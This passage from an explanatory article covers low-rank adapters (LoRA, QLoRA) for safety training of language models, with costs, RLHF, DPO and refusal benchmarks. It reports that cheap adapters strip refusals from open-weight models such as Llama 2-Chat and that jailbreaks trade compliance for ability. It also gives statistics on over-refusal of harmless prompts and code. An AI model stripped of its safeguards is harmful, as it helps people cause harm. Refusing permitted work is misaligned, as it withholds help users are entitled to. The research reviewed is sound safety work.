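# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning as a cheap way to align language models and a cheap way to remove their safeguards

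## How low-rank adapters and safety training work

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods for cheaply changing the behaviour of a trained language model. A very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, determines the text a model produces. PEFT methods train a small number of parameters, often under 1% of the total, and leave the rest fixed. The most widely used is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which a team at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Developers fine-tune models for many purposes, including teaching them to refuse harmful requests. With LoRA, a small team with a single graphics processor (GPU) can do this safety training or undo it. Many capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them, so a cheap adapter can remove their safety training. Researchers have responded with adapters that preserve safety training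 and with weights meant to resist tampering.

### The low-rank update

A model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of general text. This gives it no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, according to Isambard-AI's *LLM Fine-tuning*, a tutorial for users of a British research supercomputer. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more targeted dataset, typically hundreds to low millions of examples. At each step, the training program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one (the loss), computes how the loss would change with each trainable parameter (the gradient), and adjusts those parameters slightly to lower the loss. Full fine-tuning does this to every weight.

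Most of the weights sit in matrices that multiply a vector x as it passes through the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving such a matrix W frozen and learning a correction beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is usually between 8 and 64, while d and k are in the thousands. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but BA can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by r keeps the early updates about the same size at any rank, so the learning rate doesn't need retuning each time the rank changes.

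Low-rank adaptation assumes that the change a model needs during fine-tuning is itself low-rank. Hu and colleagues based this assumption on earlier evidence that pre-trained models can learn a task when their parameters change only within a small subspace. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. These results don't show how well the assumption holds in alignment training.

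Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is then zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until the first update. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. With A random, B changes at the first update and A begins changing at the second.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 4096 × 8 numbers in B and as many in A, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. The share is similar across a whole model. In Isambard-AI's example, a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 41.9 million trainable parameters, or 0.52%. The count grows in proportion to the rank. For the same model, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives about 3 million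 parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, which is nearly 9% of the model.

The trained matrices can be stored in a small separate file or merged into the model's weights. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved from each fine-tuning run from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a hundred customized versions took up about 354 GB, including the base model, instead of 35 TB. With separate adapters, one server can hold a single copy of the base model and answer requests for many adapters in the same batch. To merge an adapter, an operator computes W′ once and stores it in place of W. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original. Subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W, which makes it easy to switch between tasks. This reversibility is a drawback for a developer who ships safety training as a detachable adapter, because the base model still lacks that training.

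### What an adapter saves

Training takes far more memory than running a model, mostly because it also stores gradients and optimizer data. The usual estimate comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, and assumes mixed-precision training with Adam, the standard optimizer. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for its 16-bit weight and 2 for its gradient. The optimizer adds 12 bytes, with 4 for a full-precision copy of the weight, so that tiny updates are not lost to rounding, and 4 each for running averages of the gradient and its square. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB, before counting activations, the intermediate results kept for computing gradients. Isambard-AI's GPUs have 96 GiB each, about 103 GB, so full fine-tuning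 of even this fairly small model requires more than one.

Frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state, so LoRA uses only 2 bytes for each of the 8 billion frozen weights, or 16 GB in total. Only the adapter's 41.9 million parameters take the full 16 bytes each, which adds about 0.7 GB. Quantized LoRA stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which reduces the 16 GB to about 4 GB.

Activations still take up memory, and they can be large. *ZeRO* gives the example of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that needs about 60 GB for activations when it trains on 32 sequences of a thousand tokens at once. Activation checkpointing, which recomputes most activations when they are needed instead of storing them, lowers that to about 8 GB but adds a third more computation. Measured memory use for adapters is therefore higher than the arithmetic on weights suggests. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*,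 part of a benchmark of adapters on financial tasks, records 30.9 GB for a rank-8 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit frozen weights and 8.3 GB with 4-bit ones, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Halving the rank to 4 saved only about 0.01 GB, so the hardware a person needs depends on the frozen model and the activations, and hardly at all on the adapter.

Computation falls by less than memory does, to slightly more than two thirds of the cost of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab derives the figure by counting multiply-and-add operations for one square matrix W with N rows and N columns. Full fine-tuning does three things with it:

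1. In the forward pass it computes the output, y = Wx, at a cost of N² operations.
2. In the backward pass it carries the gradient from the output back to the input, so that earlier layers can learn too. This costs another N².
3. It computes the gradient for W itself, which costs a third N².

LoRA still needs the first two steps, because text has to pass through the frozen matrix and gradients have to pass back through it to reach adapters lower down. It drops only the third step and adds the forward and backward passes for the two thin matrices, which take 3NR operations each, where R is the rank. The total is 2N² + 6NR against 3N², a ratio of 2/3 + 2R/N. With N = 4096, the ratio is 0.671 at rank 8 and 0.79 at rank 256, so the saving shrinks noticeably for large adapters. The count leaves out the attention operation, which compares tokens with one another and requires a lot of computation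 on long texts. In practice, Hu and colleagues saw GPT-3's training speed rise from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens a second per GPU, or about a quarter less time per token, somewhat short of the theoretical third.

### Quantized LoRA

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a short list of values. Before 2023, it worked for running models but broke down in training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by quantizing only the frozen weights, which LoRA never updates, to 4 bits. When the program reaches a layer, it expands that layer's weights to 16 bits, multiplies by them, and passes gradients back through them to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits.

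Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, so the choice of values matters. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, and the 4-bit NormalFloat format spaces its 16 values so that about equally many weights fall to each. The program rescales the weights in blocks of 64, which keeps one extreme value from reducing precision across the whole matrix. Each block needs its own scaling constant, which adds 0.5 bits per weight. Dettmers and colleagues reduced this to 0.127 bits by quantizing the constants as well, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. They also used a paged optimizer, which moves optimizer state to ordinary computer memory when the GPU momentarily runs out.

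Together, these techniques cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB with ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning to under 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the quantized base took up 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB. QLoRA is still routinely used three years later, for example in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026).

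### Three forms of safety training

LoRA works the same way whatever the model is learning. It determines which parameters can change, and the loss determines the direction of each change, so any of the usual forms of safety training can run on an adapter or on the full set of weights.

The plainest is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. The trainer collects harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, and raises the probability the model gives to each of these responses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the loss as a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

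loss = λ × (loss on refusals to harmful requests) + (1 − λ) × (loss on answers to benign requests)

with λ between 0 and 1. The second term is there because a model that sees only refusals learns to refuse too much. A larger λ puts more emphasis on safety at some risk to usefulness.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on judgements about which of several answers is better, instead of on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors first wrote demonstrations of good behaviour, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person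 would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm used 31,000 further prompts to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. When the raters prefer refusals over harmful answers, the procedure becomes safety training.

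It is also cumbersome, with several networks to train and constant sampling from the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one, say a refusal and a compliant reply to a harmful request. Let ρ⁺ be the probability the model now gives to the preferred answer divided by the probability a fixed reference model gives it, and let ρ⁻ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss for the pair is

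loss = −log σ(β log ρ⁺ − β log ρ⁻)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how tightly the model stays near the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. LoRA suits this method well. The reference is normally the model as it stood before DPO began, so the frozen weights with the adapter switched off can serve as the reference, and no second copy has to sit in memory.

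Large developers combine the methods. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used supervised safety fine-tuning followed by DPO on adversarial and borderline examples. Throughout, it tracked how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it refused a harmless request. Newer recipes add written reasoning to the refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain supervised refusals, refusals with reasoning, and a preference-based method on three open-weight models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. None of the three methods spread refusals over many components, preserved general ability and allowed easy later correction all at once.

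### Holding the weights and renting the training

What people can do with these methods depends on who holds the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can choose the data and the loss, train on their own or rented hardware, merge the result and run it without anyone else seeing any of it. Meta asks users to accept a licence before they download Llama 3.1, but the licence places no technical restriction on the file afterwards. The developer's safety training is stored in the weights, which the new holder can edit. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that the original Llama 2-Chat models almost always refused a standard set of harmful instructions, while the versions with an adapter rarely refused them.

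A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has less control than someone who runs the model themselves. The customer sends training data, the provider runs the job, and the base weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can therefore screen the data, test the tuned model before serving it, monitor its use and withdraw it, though a given provider may not do these things, and they may not work. The underlying mathematics may be the same in both cases. The hosted service Tinker, for example, trains LoRA adapters with a default rank of 32, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*. Hosted tuning also costs more in FinLoRA's figures. FinLoRA puts a self-run adapter for its financial tasks at about $15 in rented GPU time, against $162 to tune a small Gemini model through Google's service and an estimated $312 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The comparison is loose because the models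 differ.

### Measuring refusals and ability

The most common safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It is easy to inflate because it depends on what counts as an answer. Some studies count any output without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent outputs.

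For the StrongREJECT score, a second language model grades each response on whether it refused (1 or 0), how specific it was, and how convincing it was. The last two grades run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

The StrongREJECT grader scores responses from 0 to 1. Refusals score 0, as do willing answers with no content. For other answers, the grader rescales the ratings for specificity and conviction to run from 0 to 1, then averages them. Ratings of 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for conviction give (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. The test set has 313 prompts in six categories, from illegal goods to disinformation. On 1,361 responses, phrase-matching overstated harm by 0.48 compared with the median verdict of five human raters, while the StrongREJECT grader overstated it by 0.01.

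The benchmark leaves out the hardest tasks, a limit that matters for open-weight models. Souly and colleagues chose prompts that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the responses would do no damage. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing and reasonably competent, but not that it could help with something very difficult, such as making a biological weapon.

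Low scores need the same care, because a model can get them by refusing nearly everything. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows this with four models trained from Llama 3.1 8B. As the number of plain refusals in the training data rose from 256 to 2,048, compliance with harmful requests stayed between 0 and 3%, but compliance with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous fell from 48% to 16% on one test and from 44% to 20% on another. The four models are practically the same if judged only on harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found a similar pattern in a released model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. It almost never complied with harmful prompts in dozens of languages, but it refused 32% to 45% of harmless prompts built from the same templates. That range may be too high, because human reviewers agreed that a prompt was harmless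 only 65% of the time.

General ability is the last thing to check. Neuwinger and colleagues gave the released version of Llama 3.1 8B further safety training, first supervised and then with DPO, and measured general ability along with the other outcomes. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
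|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 15.9 | 4.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| After supervised safety training | 1.7 | 14.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| After supervised training and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

The attack success rate fell by seven eighths, and DPO undid most of the extra refusals on this test. The mathematics score dropped by more than 15 points and did not recover. Such a loss is often called a safety tax, but the refusals may not have caused this one. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in.

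Ability matters just as much when someone is trying to break a model's safeguards. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks, rewordings of a prompt meant to get past refusals, to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other tests tended to lower its exam scores the most, so an attacker who relies on prompts often gets a model that complies but is less capable. Changing the weights need not reduce ability in this way. The same team included Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral trained by its makers not to refuse, in their study because it often gave high-quality harmful answers, while the safety-trained models mostly did not.

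## Whether adapters can replace full fine-tuning in alignment training

LoRA's savings help alignment only if an adapter learns human preferences about as well as full fine-tuning does. The savings would matter most in RLHF because it keeps several models in memory: the model being trained (the policy), the reward model, a frozen copy of the original model used to penalize drift, and often a value model that predicts the reward.

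### Google's comparison on preference data

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared standard RLHF with a version that used LoRA adapters on the reward model, the policy and the value model. The six datasets covered harmless replies to provocative prompts, helpful answers, summaries of Reddit posts, summaries of chat messages, operating a phone's interface, and answering questions about images. On the text tasks, the adapters made up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters.

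The table gives the results for PaLM 2 S, the largest text model trained. For most tasks, reward model accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the policies by counting harmless replies, correct phone actions and, for the other tasks, how often the policy's answer beat a baseline model's. All figures are percentages.

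| Task | Reward model, full | Reward model, adapter | Policy, full | Policy, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 76.6 | 78.7 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Helpful answers | 83.2 | 82.2 | 63.0 | 61.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 78.7 | 79.7 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Message summaries | – | – | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Phone control | 93.1 | 91.8 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

On the image questions, which used Gemini Pro, full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5.5 points over a supervised baseline and the adapter raised it by 3.9. Each method therefore did better on three of the six policies. The adapter figures are the best of several ranks, while full fine-tuning has only one figure per policy. This favors the adapter only slightly, since fixing the rank at 16 for the text and phone tasks changes only the harmlessness result, to 96.4%.

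Adapters did not match full fine-tuning on small models. Sidahmed and colleagues describe the shortfall on the smallest PaLM 2 as marginal, but the win rate on Reddit summaries dropped from 48.4% with full fine-tuning to 31.7% with the adapter. Harmlessness was 96.6% with both methods.

The paper's abstract reports that reward model training is "up to 90% faster", which means 1.9 times the speed, so a run takes a little over half as long. Peak memory for reward models fell by about half in the better cases. Reinforcement learning gained less, with at most 1.3 times the speed (about 23% less time) and up to 27% less memory. Much of that stage is spent sampling answers, scoring them and running the frozen copy of the model, and an adapter doesn't reduce the computation for any of these steps.

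The harmlessness row matters most for safety training, but it comes from a lenient test. The judge marked each reply as harmless or not, so a model that refused everything would do very well. Helpfulness had its own dataset and reward model, and no single policy had to be both helpful and harmless. The team also checked the judge against human judgments on only 50 samples. The comparison still stands because both methods faced the same judge, but it doesn't show whether an adapter balances refusing and helping as well as full fine-tuning does.

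The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a separate RLHF comparison on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. Without adapters, a small team may not be able to do reinforcement learning at all. The experiments in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) ran on a single 48 GB GPU, which had too little memory for full fine-tuning.

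### The settings that make LoRA match

Older comparisons often found LoRA somewhat worse than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of prompt-safety classifiers, collects several. Across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a small Google model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. In instruction tuning on Llama 2 7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 also did worse, and only rank 256 closed the gap.

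Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the source of the two-thirds figure for computation, attributes much of this record to poor settings. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched separately in each condition for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models put the ratio at 9.8, though a ratio of about 15 seemed to work better for very short runs. The lab has no satisfactory explanation for the ratio. An experiment that gives both methods the same learning rate therefore probably handicaps one of them.

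With tuned learning rates, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curves on two supervised datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. The lab thinks these adapters ran out of capacity. A dataset too large for the adapter slows learning but doesn't impose a fixed floor on the loss.

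The choice of layers also mattered. A language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention layers did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP layers, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results further. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting only the attention layers. Sidahmed and colleagues did this, so their near-ties may understate what LoRA can do.

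On a 10,000-example reasoning set, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) increased. Raising the rank did not help, so the likely cause is how the product BA is optimized rather than a shortage of parameters. Both methods performed best with small batches, so this weakness matters less when the batch size can be chosen freely.

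The lab has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It announced its Tinker service in the same week, according to timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). The experiments are detailed enough for others to repeat, and some of the later work below uses the same base model.

### Counting the information in a reward

The lab's boldest result concerns reinforcement learning, where even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. It had expected this from an argument about information.

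In the simplest policy gradient methods, the model writes an answer, receives a score, and shifts its parameters by

update = S × advantage

S is the direction that would make the answer the model just wrote more likely. The advantage is the answer's score minus the average score for that problem. S can be computed from the model and its answer without the reward function, so all the information in the update about which answers should be rewarded must come from the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take B distinct values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the length of the answer or the size of the model.

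In one of the lab's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B practised on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, right or wrong, the whole run supplies

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work on memorization found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits, almost twenty times the information in the rewards. Supervised training data contains far more information. Text carries around one bit per token, so 10,000 worked answers of a thousand tokens each would contain about 10 million bits. That is too many for the rank-1 adapter to memorize, though learning the general pattern may take much less capacity.

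The same calculation applies to preference training with little change. A reward model gives graded scores instead of right or wrong, so this estimate allows 8 bits for each score. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts. Ten scored answers to each would supply about 2.5 million bits, less than half of the adapter's capacity.

The argument applies only to methods that give one score per answer, and the lab itself warns that other forms of reinforcement learning could extract much more information from each attempt. It also addresses only storage. Even if a rank-1 update has room for the information, it may not be able to represent the solution, or training may not find it. A model that never earns any reward learns nothing at any rank, because its advantage is always zero.

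The lab also tested reinforcement learning only on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Safety rewards come from imperfect judges and must encourage a model to refuse some requests while answering others that look similar. The closest evidence on safety comes from Google's harmlessness runs, where rank 1 scored 98.2% and rank 16 scored 96.4%. On helpfulness, though, the win rate rose from 57.9% at rank 1 to 61.3% at rank 16, so rank 1 may not be enough for everything people want from a model.

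*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) takes the capacity argument to an extreme. Its method fixes everything in the adapter except a short list of numbers, which many layers can share. With 13 trainable numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. As the bit count predicts, supervised training with the same 13 numbers did less well, reaching only 83%.

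It is less clear how much the model learned. The same paper cites another team's result of 88.2% on GSM8K for the untrained model, so some of the 15-point gain may reflect the format of the answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

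### Disputes over rank in reinforcement learning

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, then averaged its scores over six tests. Full fine-tuning reached 44.9%, rank-32 LoRA 42.5%, and rank-1 LoRA 40.5%, the same as the model before training. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum trainable capacity, and they urge people to stop using plain LoRA for it.

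That advice goes further than the evidence supports. Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and when they varied it for LoRA, they tried only lower rates. If LoRA needs a rate ten times higher, their adapters may have learned too slowly. Rank 16 scored 43.9%, above rank 32, so differences of a point or so are probably noise. The best alternative on the small model was DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of each weight vector separately. It beat LoRA by 4.1 points on that model and by 0.2 points on a 7-billion-parameter model.

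Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that high-rank adapters failed. They trained the base version of Qwen3 8B, with no prior supervised stage, on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 79% from rank 1 to rank 32 but fell sharply above rank 64. The table also shows results for larger batches, which mean fewer updates in a single pass through the data.

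| LoRA rank | Batch 64 (674 updates) | Batch 128 (337 updates) | Batch 256 (168 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Repeating the key settings with a different random seed gave almost the same pattern, but the cause remains uncertain. An earlier abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributed the failure to degenerate solutions that earn reward without coherent reasoning. The more cautious November version reports that the failed rank-256 adapter spread its update over about 18 effective directions, compared with about 14 for the rank-64 adapter that worked, so a narrow update cannot be the whole explanation. At batch size 256, the high-rank adapters stayed near zero throughout training, so they never began to learn, rather than learning and then breaking down.

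Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse on the same base model, but it tuned the learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat kept the learning rate and training budget fixed, and they accept that tuning could move the boundary. *SRPO* (2026) is another counterexample, because its rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a competition mathematics test. However, the model received feedback on every token, which is easier to learn from than a single score.

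The cliff looks avoidable in safety training, because developers usually apply reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, when the model can already produce answers worth rewarding. Kazakov and Javat say their boundaries may not transfer to that case. In their main run, rank 1 scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, so the result doesn't count against small adapters. Full fine-tuning ranged from 64% to 78% over three seeds, so it is safest to treat the two as level. On this point Kazakov and Javat agree with Thinking Machines Lab and disagree with Yin and colleagues.

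### Equal scores from different weights

These disputes are all about performance, and differences in learning rate, batch size and starting model could explain much of the disagreement. Other researchers accept that the two methods can score equally and study what else changes in the model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues examined the weights in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025).

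Any matrix W splits into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps one input direction v to one output direction u, with its strength set by the singular value σ. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest pieces before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly kept the original directions and adjusted them slightly. LoRA added strong new directions, which they named intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the original ones. In Llama 2 7B, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

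They then tested whether intruders cause forgetting, the loss of a model's earlier abilities during fine-tuning. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, they scaled the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its size. This lowered accuracy on the mathematics task by 0.1% and reduced forgetting by a third. Scaling down an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. Intruders therefore cause forgetting, and performance on the new task hardly depends on their full strength.

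LoRA nonetheless forgot less than full fine-tuning overall, even where the two reached the same accuracy on the new task. But a high learning rate or a poor choice of the scaling constant α could make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning, and high learning rates also produced more intruders. High-rank adapters forgot much more with α fixed at 8 than with α at twice the rank, though they did equally well on the target task. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32 for every rank and mainly tracked loss and reward on the target task, measures that would not reveal such a difference in forgetting.

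Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, found a similar split between scores and side effects in reinforcement learning. They measured how far the model's output had drifted from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_new(y) × log(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

where the sum runs over possible outputs y. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is the usual basis of RLHF's drift penalty. In 300-step runs on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, drift rose with rank, and ranks of 64 and above drifted about ten times as far as ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions barely changed.

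They also proved that drift in a one-layer network has an upper limit that grows with the square root of the rank. Unlike ordinary LoRA, the version in the proof starts both matrices at random values and leaves out the division by r, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

Without the drift penalty, full fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model collapsed to zero reward in one experiment. A rank-16 adapter scored just under 4 with or without the penalty. A low rank may therefore partly replace the penalty and save the compute needed to run the frozen copy. The experiment used only one seed, and the runs shared fixed settings, so the training steps may have been too large for full fine-tuning.

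Less drift and less forgetting would both suit safety training, which aims to change how a model handles dangerous requests and little else. This advantage may not last through repeated fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each round added intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one, with the lowest-rank models losing the most. Safety training is often one of several training stages, and users may add more after release, but none of these experiments measured whether refusals fade in the same way. Shuttleworth and colleagues see their result as a reason to keep adapters separate instead of merging them, though safety training kept in a separate adapter could be removed.

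## Adapters as safety patches that spare a model's abilities

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other things. The loss is easiest to see in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!" After five passes through the data, the attack success rate had fallen from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests had fallen from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is lower than the 40.8% scored by the underlying chat model before any reasoning training.

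*SAVeR²* (2026), one of the latest attempts to avoid this loss, defines it as

safety tax = reasoning accuracy before safety training − reasoning accuracy after

whenever the result is positive. The definition leaves open why accuracy fell. A model that has forgotten some mathematics and a model that refuses to do mathematics can get the same score, and the remedies may differ.

### Rank-1 refusal training

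If refusing takes only a small change to the weights, much of what full fine-tuning changes may be unnecessary. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, started from this idea. Earlier work had traced refusal to one or a few directions inside a model, but they found that full fine-tuning on refusals spread its update over many more. They measured the spread with the stable rank, which depends on the update's singular values:

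stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 10 for ten equally strong directions and a little over 1 for one strong direction and several faint ones. In most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100. A rank-1 adapter keeps it at 1 for every matrix, which leaves less room for changes that accidentally disturb reasoning.

They tested the idea on three open-weight models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. They added rank-1 adapters to the MLP layers only and trained them on data from Huang and colleagues. A judge model, Llama Guard 3, classified the answers to 310 StrongREJECT prompts as safe or unsafe. The reasoning benchmarks were AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming).

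Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. The adapters made them about as safe and barely changed their reasoning scores. On the 7B model, the safety score with adapters was about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning scores fell slightly in some cases, such as the 14B model on programming.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also looked for the smallest adapter that would work on the 14B model. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Within each MLP layer, adapting only the up-projection, the matrix that expands the layer's input, worked better than adapting the whole layer. Adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 worked as well as adapting all of them on AIME and GPQA and slightly worse on programming, while adapting early or late layers worked noticeably worse. The comparisons used the best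 checkpoints from each run, chosen by their scores on the same tests, so small differences between configurations may not hold up elsewhere.

Full fine-tuning may also look worse in this comparison than it needs to. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, although Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for full fine-tuning is about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. Huang and colleagues used the same high rate when they first measured the safety tax. Part of the loss also came from the model refusing to write harmless code, which makes it less useful, though it may still be able to write that code. Standard programming tests begin the answer for the model, which pushes it to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that opening because it hid how often the fully fine-tuned model would otherwise refuse.

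They also offer a theory of when adapters should help. In a simplified model based on linear regression, an adapter whose rank is larger than the new task requires damages the old ability roughly in proportion to

(rank used − rank needed) / (dimensions of the old ability)

Reasoning presumably draws on many dimensions, so a few surplus ranks do little harm. The theory predicts that LoRA will help less when the ability to be preserved is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found LoRA "no longer effective" when they gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

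### Patches trained on harmful requests alone

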